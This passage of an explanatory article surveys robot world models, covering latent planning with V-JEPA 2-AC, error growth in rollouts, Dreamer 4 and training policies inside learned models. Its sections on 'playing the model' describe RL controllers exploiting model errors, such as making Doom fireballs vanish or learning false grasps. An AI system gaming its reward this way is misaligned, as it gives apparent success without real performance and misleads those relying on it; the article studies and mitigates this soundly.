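The score depends only on the predicted end state. If the shortest path to the tray goes through the wine glass, that path gets a worse score only if the model predicts that the glass will be toppled at the end.

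Trying every action is out of the question. With ten possible values for each of an action's seven numbers, there are ten million actions, and a hundred trillion sequences of two. The computer uses the cross-entropy method instead, which narrows the search in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of candidate actions at random from a bell curve.
2. Predict the result of each and compute its distance from the goal.
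3. Keep the few best candidates, and move and narrow the bell curve to fit them.
4. Repeat, and finally return the centre of the curve.

For example, suppose the hand needs to move 6 cm to the left, and the first 100 candidates come from a bell curve centred on no movement with a spread of 5 cm. If the model is accurate, the ten best candidates will lie between about 4.7 and 7.3 cm. The second batch is drawn from a curve fitted to those ten, and the ten best in that batch will be within about a millimetre of 6 cm. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidates to choose one action, 800 in each of ten rounds. Assran and colleagues limit each action to a movement of about 13 cm because larger ones are rare in the training data.

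V-JEPA 2-AC uses model-predictive control, so the robot plans again from a new picture after every action. This makes up for much of the inaccuracy in its predictions. In one test, the correct move was 10 cm along one axis, but the model predicted that a move of about 5 cm would end closest to the goal. If every plan covered half the remaining distance, four plans would bring the hand within about 6 mm of the goal. The real arm was less precise, but in the reaching tests it always came within 4 cm of its target.

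### Trials in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in Droid, and collected no data there beforehand. The trials were therefore zero-shot for the rooms and objects, but the system had trained on the same type of arm. They compared it with Octo, a VLA trained on over a million robot recordings, after training Octo further on all of Droid and giving it goal images too. V-JEPA 2-AC had used 23,000 recordings. The success rates below combine ten trials in each lab.

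| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The advantage in picking and placing is too large to be luck. With 20 trials, an observed success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%, and an observed 15% with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. Smaller differences are weak evidence. For example, the robot succeeded 16 times at picking up and placing a cup but only 13 times at grasping one, although the first task includes the second. The two tasks used different goal images, which could explain the gap, but it could also be chance.

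Both systems had access to the same robot recordings, so the trials are good evidence that planning can get more out of those recordings than imitation does. The trials are much weaker evidence about VLAs in general, because Octo dates from 2024 and developers have since released stronger VLAs.

### Camera position, sub-goals and short plans

The trials also needed more human help than "zero-shot" suggests. V-JEPA 2-AC gets no information about the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which direction is, for example, "forward" for the arm. Often the arm's base is out of view, and then the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the direction. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all the experiments.

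For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten, and the final goal for the last four. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages. Such pictures are easy to make in a lab, but few people would want to photograph a tidy kitchen so that a robot could use the picture as a goal. They suggest language as a more natural way to state goals.

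The intermediate pictures were necessary because the plans were short. In the timed trials, the computer planned only one action ahead. Suppose the final picture shows the cup on the tray and the hand beside it. To fetch the cup, the empty hand must first move away from the tray, which makes the scene look *less* like the final picture, so a computer planning one action ahead will keep the hand where it is. With a longer plan, it could predict that moving away first eventually brings the scene closer to the final picture. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the predictions become less accurate.

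### How errors grow in a rollout

In the first section's example, an error of two millimetres a step added up to three centimetres after fifteen steps. A small error can also lead to a much larger one. If the predicted cup is two millimetres closer to the edge of the counter than the real one, the model may predict that it falls off when the real one stays on the counter.

Two numbers are enough to put a limit on this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the model makes in one step when it starts from the true state. Let $L$ be the model's sensitivity to its starting point, so that if two starting states differ by a certain distance, the predictions from them differ by at most $L$ times that distance. The error $e$ after each step then consists of the old error, multiplied by up to $L$, plus a new one:

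$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

If the rollout starts from an accurate observation, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1+L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$ after three. Summing the series for $T$ steps gives

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

for any $L$ other than 1. With an error of 2 mm per step and $L = 1.2$, the limit after ten steps is about 52 mm, as this table shows.

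| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 3 | 5 mm | 6 mm | 7 mm |
| 10 | 9 mm | 20 mm | 52 mm |
| 20 | 10 mm | 40 mm | 373 mm |

Sensitivity matters far more than the error per step in a long rollout. When $L$ is below 1, as when a cup slides into a corner from wherever it starts, each error shrinks over later steps and the total stays below 10 mm. When $L$ is above 1, halving the error per step halves the total, but a few more steps double it again. These totals are worst cases, since real errors partly cancel.

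Replanning helps because each new picture resets the prediction error to roughly zero. A robot that executes ten actions from one plan may end up 52 mm from its predicted position. If it replans after every action, it is never more than about 2 mm from the latest prediction. However, the choice of each action can still depend on an inaccurate forecast of the ninth or tenth step, and replanning cannot undo damage such as a broken glass. A search through thousands of candidate plans also tends to find those whose predicted results are better than their real ones, which becomes a serious problem when a policy trains inside a model.

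It is also possible to avoid the chain of predictions altogether. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, modified LeWorldModel so that it predicts the result of several actions in one go, directly from the latest real observation:

$$\hat z_{t+k} = G(z_t,\, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1})$$

No prediction is used as input to another, so early errors cannot multiply. Predicting ten steps ahead is still harder than predicting one, but in Gao and Xu's tests, errors grew considerably more slowly than before. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 85.8% to 90.5%. Most of the gain came from navigating between two rooms, where success rose from 87% to 98%. Success at pushing a block into position stayed at 96%.

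### Pixels or latents

LeCun objects that predicting pixels wastes capacity on details such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. Assran and colleagues tested how well a robot can plan by predicting pixels. They trained Cosmos, NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter video generator, further on Droid so that its predictions depended on the robot's actions. They then ran the same kind of search with it on the same graphics card, an RTX 4090.

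| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates evaluated per action | 8,000 | 800 |
| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Time per candidate | 0.002 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Success at reaching | 100% | 80% |
| Success at placing a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Success at placing a box | 50% | 0% |

Cosmos took about 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC per candidate. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, so it requires over an hour of planning with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

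The comparison is not entirely fair to video generators. Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from, so some of its failures may be due to a poorer search. The developers of the rival method adapted Cosmos themselves, though they did adjust its training to improve it, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. Cosmos also predicts a compressed code, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture, rather than raw pixels. It generates this code by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many passes through the network.

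Those repeated passes seem to account for much of the planning time. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion-based navigation planners. One predicted the codes of an image generator and needed at least 128 passes per prediction. The other predicted the latent representations of V-JEPA 2.1, an improved version of V-JEPA 2, and needed only eight. This second planner took 10.6 seconds to plan a route instead of 103.2, with about the same accuracy, even though its representations were at least 80 times larger.

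Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained a latent model, LaLa-World, and a diffusion-based generator, RAEv2, on the same data, with the same image encoder and predictors of about the same size. LaLa-World averaged a planning score of 59.4%, compared with 48.0% for RAEv2. It planned 13.9 times faster than RAEv2 when RAEv2 used five passes per prediction, and 2.9 times faster when RAEv2 used one.

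The latent model still wins, but by much less than a factor of 150. RAEv2 also generates its predictions in the same encoder's latent space, so the experiment compares one-pass prediction with diffusion more than it compares latents with pixels. RAEv2 planned better with five passes than with one and might have improved further with 50, but Song and colleagues estimated that testing 50 would take 25 days on eight high-end processors.

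Researchers whose models generate pixels can reply that a video is easier to check than a list of 360,448 numbers. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point about robot policies that use a video generator's internal features instead of its finished video. The features take less computation to produce than the video, but they are harder to interpret and inspect.

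A more serious reply is that an encoder may discard something the robot needs. Maes and colleagues attached a decoder to LeWorldModel after training, and its pictures showed the general layout of the scene but not the exact angle of the gripper. V-JEPA 2 has a similar weakness. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues used its representations to estimate how far away things were in indoor photographs, the typical error was 0.64 metres, about twice the error with V-JEPA 2.1. Training on pixels penalises a network for losing such details. Pixel targets also can't collapse, because they come from the camera, not the network.

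Advocates of latents can answer most of these objections. Engineers can add a decoder for inspection without training the model to produce pixels, as Maes and colleagues did. V-JEPA 2.1 recovered much of the missing spatial detail by predicting representations for the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, and by applying the loss at several depths in the encoder. Video that looks realistic may also be inaccurate. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, calls it unclear whether realistic video generators reliably capture physical laws or can help with planning.

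The evidence so far favors latent prediction for planners that must compare thousands of candidate actions, mainly because it takes much less computation. This advantage shrinks when a robot needs only one prediction per decision, as with some video-based policies.

### The best planners of 2026

V-JEPA 2.1 has the strongest new results on a real arm. Mur-Labadia and colleagues repeated the cup tasks with the new encoder, and grasping success rose from 60% to 70%. It rose to 80% when they let the system plan eight steps ahead instead of one. Each task had only ten trials, so the full improvement was two more successful grasps. The older V-JEPA 2 got worse with longer plans, as one would expect if its errors grew faster. Picking and placing stayed at 80%. Most of the remaining failures involved the gripper closing too early, or opening slightly on the way and dropping the cup.

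LeWorldModel is a small planner with 15 million parameters. It trains on a single graphics card in a few hours and describes each frame with 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues found that it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a model built on a large pretrained image encoder. In Gao and Xu's comparison, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of block-pushing trials, compared with 74% for DINO-WM. DINO-WM was better at moving a cube with a robot arm, succeeding in 86% of trials, compared with 74% for LeWorldModel. All these tasks were simulated.

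Most latent planners also work for only one robot or game, a limitation that LaLa-World addresses. The same two numbers can represent a displacement in one dataset and a force in another, so Song and colleagues translate actions into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up". This lets one predictor learn from seven datasets and from captioned video without recorded actions. It averaged 72.1% on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best of the models trained separately for each setting. In a simulated kitchen absent from its training, it succeeded at 41% of reaching tasks and 47% of placing tasks. Song and colleagues did not run it on a physical robot.

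Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and task. In Song and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel succeeded at block pushing 59.4% of the time, compared with the 96% reported elsewhere. The gap is probably due to differences in the planning settings and in how the models were trained. Hostility to the model is very unlikely to be the reason, because Maes co-wrote both LeWorldModel and LaLa-World.

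### Is planning fast enough for real-time control?

Planning from camera images is still too slow for an arm that has to react quickly. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts in steps of a quarter of a second, so a planner would have to choose each action within that time to keep up. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that one-step plans take 3 seconds per action on an A100 data-centre processor, which is 12 times too long. The eight-step plans that gave the best grasping results took 14 seconds. In Assran and colleagues' trials, the arm finished each movement before receiving the next command, so a long search only made the task slower. But if somebody had bumped the counter during the search, the plan would have been out of date before the arm moved.

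Smaller models can plan faster. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel completes a full plan in under a second. Gao and Xu measured 33.7 seconds for LeWorldModel's search and 16.1 seconds for their faster version. The two papers' timings are clearly not comparable, but in Gao and Xu's measurements the new version took about half as long. A robot can also execute several actions from each plan before it searches again, as LeWorldModel does. It then searches less often for the same amount of movement, but goes longer without correcting its errors.

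Planning can already be fast enough when the model doesn't predict images. In *K-PWM*, Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts sensor readings, such as the position of the hand, with equations simple enough to compute quickly. Its planner, a relative of the cross-entropy method, took 5.6 milliseconds per step for a simulated Franka arm. The controller needed a new command every 20 milliseconds, and the planner met that deadline on three of four simulated robots and missed it by 2 milliseconds on the fourth. However, the robots only had to trace circles in the air, and a model of the hand's position can't predict that the arm will hit a wine glass.

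A robot can also use latent predictions without the search. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2.1's representations to train a policy that outputs actions directly, so the robot makes one prediction per decision instead of thousands.

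## Can an agent learn a skill entirely inside a learned model?

A policy can practise inside a world model, learning by trial and error on predicted outcomes. Once trained, it can choose movements without the search that a planner repeats before each one. Agents have learned video games this way from recordings alone, and in 2026 several groups used the method to improve policies for real robot arms. The method's main weakness is that a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of learning the task.

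### Practising on predictions

The idea goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), which learned both from real experience and from experience generated by a model. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, is a typical modern version. Applied to the cup and the wine glass, its training would go like this:

1. Learn the dynamics. From recorded images and actions, the world model learns to predict the next latent representation.
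2. Add a reward predictor. A small network learns to estimate the reward at each moment from the latent representation, for example one point when the cup lands on the tray. Another estimates whether the attempt is over.
3. Generate rollouts. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction. DreamerV3 continues for 16 steps.
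4. Estimate what comes later. A value predictor, or critic, estimates the total reward still to come, so a rollout can stop after 16 steps even if the cup needs 60 to reach the tray.
5. Update the policy. Actions that led to more than the critic expected become more likely, and the others less likely.

In its simplest form, the estimate for a rollout of $H$ steps is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^H v_{t+H}$$

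where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $v$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$, set to 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a 16-step rollout earns nothing but ends with the cup above the tray, a state the critic values at 0.8. Then $R_t$ is $0.997^{16} \times 0.8$, or about 0.76. If the critic valued the starting state at only 0.6, the rollout went better than expected, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat those actions. DreamerV3 actually averages such estimates over rollouts of different lengths. It never has to decode an image during this practice, which keeps the rollouts cheap.

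PlaNet used this kind of recurrent latent model to search for actions. The first Dreamer, also from 2019, instead trained a policy inside one. DreamerV3 worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. It did this within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. DayDreamer, published by Philipp Wu and colleagues in 2022, ran the same kind of algorithm on physical robots. Without a simulator, a four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour.

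These agents all kept acting in the real environment while they learned. If the policy came to rely on an error in the model, its next real attempt would go badly, and the recording of that attempt would help correct the model.

### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that safeguard. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and had no access to the game until its final test. They chose this setting because it resembles robotics, where running a half-trained policy on real equipment can be dangerous. The agent's goal was to get a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making a series of better tools and digging deep underground. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

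Dreamer 4's encoder, called a tokenizer, divides each frame into 960 patches. During training, up to 90% of the patches are hidden at random, and a decoder rebuilds the whole frame from a compressed code. The code contains 8,192 numbers, compared with 691,200 colour values in the frame. So unlike V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 learns its representation by reconstructing pixels, although it later predicts only these codes.

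The dynamics model predicts the next code from the previous ones and the player's actions. Like Cosmos, it uses diffusion, so each prediction takes several passes through the network. With 64 passes per frame, an early version produced 0.8 frames a second on one H100 processor, far below Minecraft's 20. Cutting the passes to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but made the video much less realistic. Its distance from real footage, by a standard measure, rose from 306 to 875.

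The remedy was to give the network the size of each step from noise towards the clean code as an input, and to train it so that one large step ends where two half-sized steps would. This brought the measure back down to 329 with four passes. Further changes reduced it to 57 at 21 frames a second, fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time.

In the first of three training phases, the tokenizer and the dynamics model learn from the recordings. Only a small part of the video needs recorded actions, as a later section describes.

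In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add a policy and a reward predictor to the same network. The policy learns to imitate the human players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, and the reward predictor learns from the game's log of which items the players obtained. The policy receives the task as an input, but the dynamics model, which predicts the future, does not, because it might then learn that iron tends to appear whenever somebody is looking for it. The dynamics model also continues to train on an even sample of the footage, since a selection of successes would make its predictions too optimistic.

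The third phase is imagination training. The main network is frozen, and only the policy and a new critic learn, from rollouts that begin at recorded moments. With plus and minus signs for averages over the steps that turned out better or worse than the critic expected, the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\,\overline{\ln \pi(a\mid s)}^{\,+} + \tfrac12\,\overline{\ln \pi(a\mid s)}^{\,-} + 0.3\;\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

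The first two terms make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. They don't depend on *how much* better or worse the result was, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. The last term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that imitated humans.

Hafner and colleagues then tested each agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. The VLA in this table is Gemma 3, a Google model that was pretrained on images and text and then trained further to imitate the players.

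| Item obtained | VLA (Gemma 3) | Dreamer 4 before imagination training | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Imagination training made almost no difference to the success rate for easy items but raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29%. In successful episodes, it also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3, compared with 31.1 for the VLA. The diamonds are a milestone, but the agent obtained only seven in the 290 episodes where it had made the pickaxe it needed.

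The middle column and the VLA column both show pure imitation, but the agent in the middle column, which started from the world model's features, did better than the VLA, which started from Gemma's. Hafner and colleagues infer that learning to predict video teaches a network things that are useful for making decisions. That is plausible, but the VLA may have done worse partly because it saw less Minecraft. It trained only on the segments that led up to a completed task, while the world model had trained on all the recordings.

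Dreamer 4 also relied on people for its plan to get a diamond, much as people supplied intermediate pictures to V-JEPA 2-AC. During the test, it followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from "mine log" to "mine diamond". It had learned to carry out these steps but did not have to work out what they were.

As a separate check on the model, a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, rowing a boat and fighting monsters, and completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, a player completed five, partly because Oasis would "autocomplete" a few placed blocks into a large structure nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

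### Playing the model instead of the game

Unlike a person trying to build a wall inside a model, a policy is trained to get a high score. If an error in the model produces high scores, training will reinforce the actions that trigger the error.

Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018 with the shooting game Doom. Their agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw from across a room, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counted as solving the task. They recorded an agent moving at random, trained a world model on the recordings, and trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

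The model outputs probabilities for possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely state, and at a high one it becomes erratic. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
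| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature played almost perfectly in the model but did no better in the game than moving at random, which scores 210. At that temperature the model's monsters hardly ever fired, so the controller had nothing to learn. In other runs the monsters did start to fire, but the controller found ways of moving that made the fireballs fade away as they formed. *AI Finds a Way*, a 2026 collection of such cases, describes the agent as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network".

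Raising the temperature made these tricks unreliable. A movement that puts out a fireball in one rollout may fail in the next, whereas dodging works in both. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the model, because the model had become harder. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the controller learned less. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference paper on the same work, recommends raising the temperature to stop a controller exploiting the model's flaws. However, the best setting can only be found by testing in the real game.

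Some of this is simple statistics. Suppose ten policies all succeed half the time, and a model's estimate for each is typically off by ten percentage points in a random direction. The policy that looks best will appear to succeed about 65% of the time. With a thousand policies, that figure rises to about 82%, although the true success rate is still 50%. Training effectively compares a huge number of policies, and it moves towards those the model overrates instead of sampling errors at random. This is one reason *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model good enough to rank policies may still be unsafe to train them in.

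The problem of the vanishing fireball also occurs in robotics. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model predicting a successful grasp where the real gripper comes away empty. A reward predictor applied to the predicted video will count this as a success, and the policy will learn to repeat the failed grasp. In the paper's simulated experiments, success inside the model kept rising while success in the environment lagged behind.

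This drift is not inevitable. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to replay the actions that policies had performed inside a model during training. Agreement between the model's verdicts and the simulator's rose from 63% to 80% over 50 rounds of training, even in a model without their corrections. It should have fallen if the policies had increasingly been exploiting the model's errors. Perhaps competent actions are easier to predict than clumsy ones. But 80% agreement still leaves many wrong rewards.

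### Objective mismatch

A world model is usually trained to minimise its average prediction error, but learning a good policy from it depends on how well its predictions distinguish good actions from bad ones. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch" in 2020, after finding that models with lower prediction error did not reliably produce better control.

Whether the robot's fingertips have closed on the cup's handle affects very few pixels. A model can therefore reduce its average pixel error for a long time by predicting the wood grain more accurately, without getting any better at predicting whether the cup will rise when the hand does.

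Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch by giving several video models the same recorded actions, some of which had led to success and some to failure, and having a reward predictor score the resulting videos. They calculated how often a successful sequence scored higher than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Their starting model scored 0.712. Self Forcing, an existing method for improving generated video, roughly halved a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 20.2 to 10.5, but did not improve the ranking score, which was 0.699.

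The paper's own method, GroundedDream, trains the video model on a different comparison. For each recorded attempt, the model generates a long video from the same first image and actions. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turns the real and generated videos into latent representations, and another network learns to tell them apart. The video model is then trained to make them indistinguishable. Because the actions are the same, any consistent difference is a mistake about what those actions do. The comparison also covers several seconds, so it can detect that a cup that seemed to be in the gripper stayed behind when the arm lifted.

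This raised the ranking score to 0.849 and improved the pictures. When Liu and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2's representations with those of an image compressor, the score was 0.793, which suggests that what the encoder represents matters a good deal. On longer tasks of about 25 seconds, the score rose from 0.593 to only 0.665, so even the corrected model often confuses success and failure on them.

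Better prediction and better control often go together, as they did in this case. Objective mismatch means only that one is weak evidence for the other, especially when prediction is measured by how realistic the video looks.

### Ways to limit exploitation

Short rollouts give the model's errors less time to grow. They work best when they start from real recorded states, as in DreamerV3. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model doesn't have to predict all the steps leading up to it.

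*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a task that takes about 70 seconds, in which a two-armed robot packs a phone into a box and closes the lid. If a policy completes each of the four stages 70% of the time, it reaches the last one in only 34% of its rollouts, and by then the model has been running on its own predictions for most of a minute. In those predictions, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided the task by hand and began a quarter of the rollouts at each stage, from recorded images. The real robot's success rate rose from 30% to 75%, compared with 55% for training on full-length rollouts with a reward for each stage.

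Short rollouts alone were not enough. When Zhou and colleagues started rollouts at each stage only as often as the policy would naturally have reached it, success on the robot fell to 20%, mainly because the policy failed to close the lid. These numbers are rough, with only 20 trials per version, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference at the last stage, where the policy succeeded in 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 without this change.

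**Uncertainty penalties** discourage the policy from going where the model is likely to be wrong. In MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, the policy trains on a reduced reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. A common way to get $u$ is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. A robot arm that had never swung a cup fast would then find fast swings unattractive, whatever the models predicted. The weakness is that models with the same training data can share the same mistake. If only empty cups moved fast in the recordings, the models will all agree that fast swings are safe.

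The last term of Dreamer 4's loss keeps the policy near demonstrated behaviour by penalising departures from it. Raising an action's probability from 10% to 50% adds about 0.5 to this penalty, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% adds about 2.8. A move that no human player used is therefore worth learning only if its predicted return is high, which discourages odd tricks but unfortunately also discourages brilliant moves.

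Even the randomness that a policy needs for trial and error can make its movements too different from those in the recordings. Zhou and colleagues found that adding separate random noise to each command in a short sequence made the arm jitter in a way that was absent from the model's training data. When they shifted the whole sequence by the same random amount, the policy still tried new movements, but smooth ones. This version succeeded 93% of the time on a simulated bottle task, compared with 77% for the jittery version.

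Researchers can also update the model as the policy improves. Jiang and colleagues paused training, recorded the improved policy in the real environment, updated the model and continued. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one, average success on two sets of simulated tasks was 82.5%. A variant without these updates reached 77.5% with 2,500 recordings of the original policy, so recordings of the improved policy helped more than the same number of extra recordings of the original. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports a 95% success rate at closing a drawer on a real robot after a similar update. But such updates require real-world trials, which training inside the model was meant to avoid.

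**Predicting only reward and value** addresses the cause of objective mismatch. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules. Its model maps the present position to a latent representation and updates that representation for each move the search considers. The model is trained to predict only the reward, the eventual result and the move that the search would choose, not the next board or image, so the representation can omit anything irrelevant to those predictions.

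The theory behind this is called value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out in 2020. A model with predictions $\hat p$ and $\hat r$ is equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions $v$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[\hat r + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[r + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr]$$

for every state and every policy in the set. Two kitchens that differ only in the reflection of a lamp can share one model, because no relevant value depends on the lamp. The smaller the set of policies and value functions, the more the model may leave out.

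But such a model depends on its reward, so it may no longer apply when the goal changes. A model that kept only what mattered for trays may not include the sink's location. Such models also cannot learn much from video without rewards. Equivalence holds only for the chosen set of policies, so a policy that changes a lot in training can still reach states where the model is wrong. MuZero could correct such errors by playing an enormous number of real games, but a robot arm cannot gather that much real experience.

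### Robot policies improved inside video models

Three papers from 2026 each took a robot policy trained by imitation, improved it by reinforcement learning inside a video model, and tested it on physical robots. They used different combinations of the remedies above.

| Work | Robot and tasks | Before | After | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% | 30 |
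| Jiang and colleagues | AgileX Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% | 30 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Same Piper tasks, newer VLA (π0.5) | 34.4% | 56.7% | 30 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ARX-5 arms, six tasks | 39.2% | 55.8% | 20 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Packing a phone | 30% | 75% | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues | AgileX two-armed robot, four tasks | 31.0% | 51.0% | 50 |

The gains are consistent enough that the method clearly works, although the first two papers come largely from the same group. The size of the gains varies a lot by task. On the Franka arm, success at putting a banana on a plate rose from 37% to 87%. On the Piper, a cheaper and less precise arm, success at folding a towel rose from 10% to 20%. Soft objects are hard to predict, and the Piper doesn't always move exactly as commanded.

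Liu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the quality of the model matters. They trained one policy in their corrected model and another in the original, using the same real recordings for both. The policy trained in the original model reached 39.0%, so a flawed model still helped, but less than half as much. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a related procedure. On four real tasks, policies finished 12 to 24 percentage points higher when they were improved with a model adjusted to follow actions more closely than when they were improved with a standard one. In cup stacking, the policy went from 48% to 68% with the adjusted model and from 48% to 56% with the standard one. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 43.4% to 75.1% on four tasks, after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model.

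None of these robots learned its skill entirely inside a model. Each policy first learned from human demonstrations, 100 for each of Zhou and colleagues' six tasks and ten for each of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The policy then attempted each task on the real robot, 120 times in Zhou's study and 80 in Liu's, to record both successes and failures for training the video model. It practiced inside the model only after that. Liu and colleagues also tested their policies with the objects in the same five positions they had used for the recordings, so their results show better performance on a familiar task but don't show that the policies can handle new ones.

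A robot can also learn from real and imagined practice at the same time. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot kept learning on the real task while a world model generated extra experience from each attempt. It averaged 82% on five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method that learns only from real attempts and human corrections.

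## Do robots trained to predict video generalise better?

A world action model (WAM) includes a video model as part of its policy, in the hope that a network that can predict how an unfamiliar task should look will also be able to do it. So far, WAMs seem to handle new tasks better than vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained on the same robot recordings. But VLAs trained on far more robot recordings often match WAMs and sometimes outperform them.

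### Why start from a video generator?

A VLA starts from a network trained mostly on still images and text. Such a network can recognise a shoelace, but a still picture doesn't show how a knot comes undone. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned to move objects from robot data and to recognise her face from web data. The VLA fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data never included that skill. A video generator's training clips show knots coming undone, cloth folding and water pouring. If the generator can already produce the right motion, the robot only has to learn which commands cause it.

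With $o$ for images, $a$ for actions, $q$ for the robot's own joint readings and $c$ for the instruction, Ye and colleagues split the problem in two:

$$p(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, q, c) = p(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, q, c)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{next}}, q)$$

The first factor predicts a video of the task. The second, inverse dynamics, infers the commands from that video without using the instruction. So a robot that has learned how its commands change the picture can, in principle, do any task for which it can generate a good video. To learn this, it needs recordings of varied movements, but not of every task.

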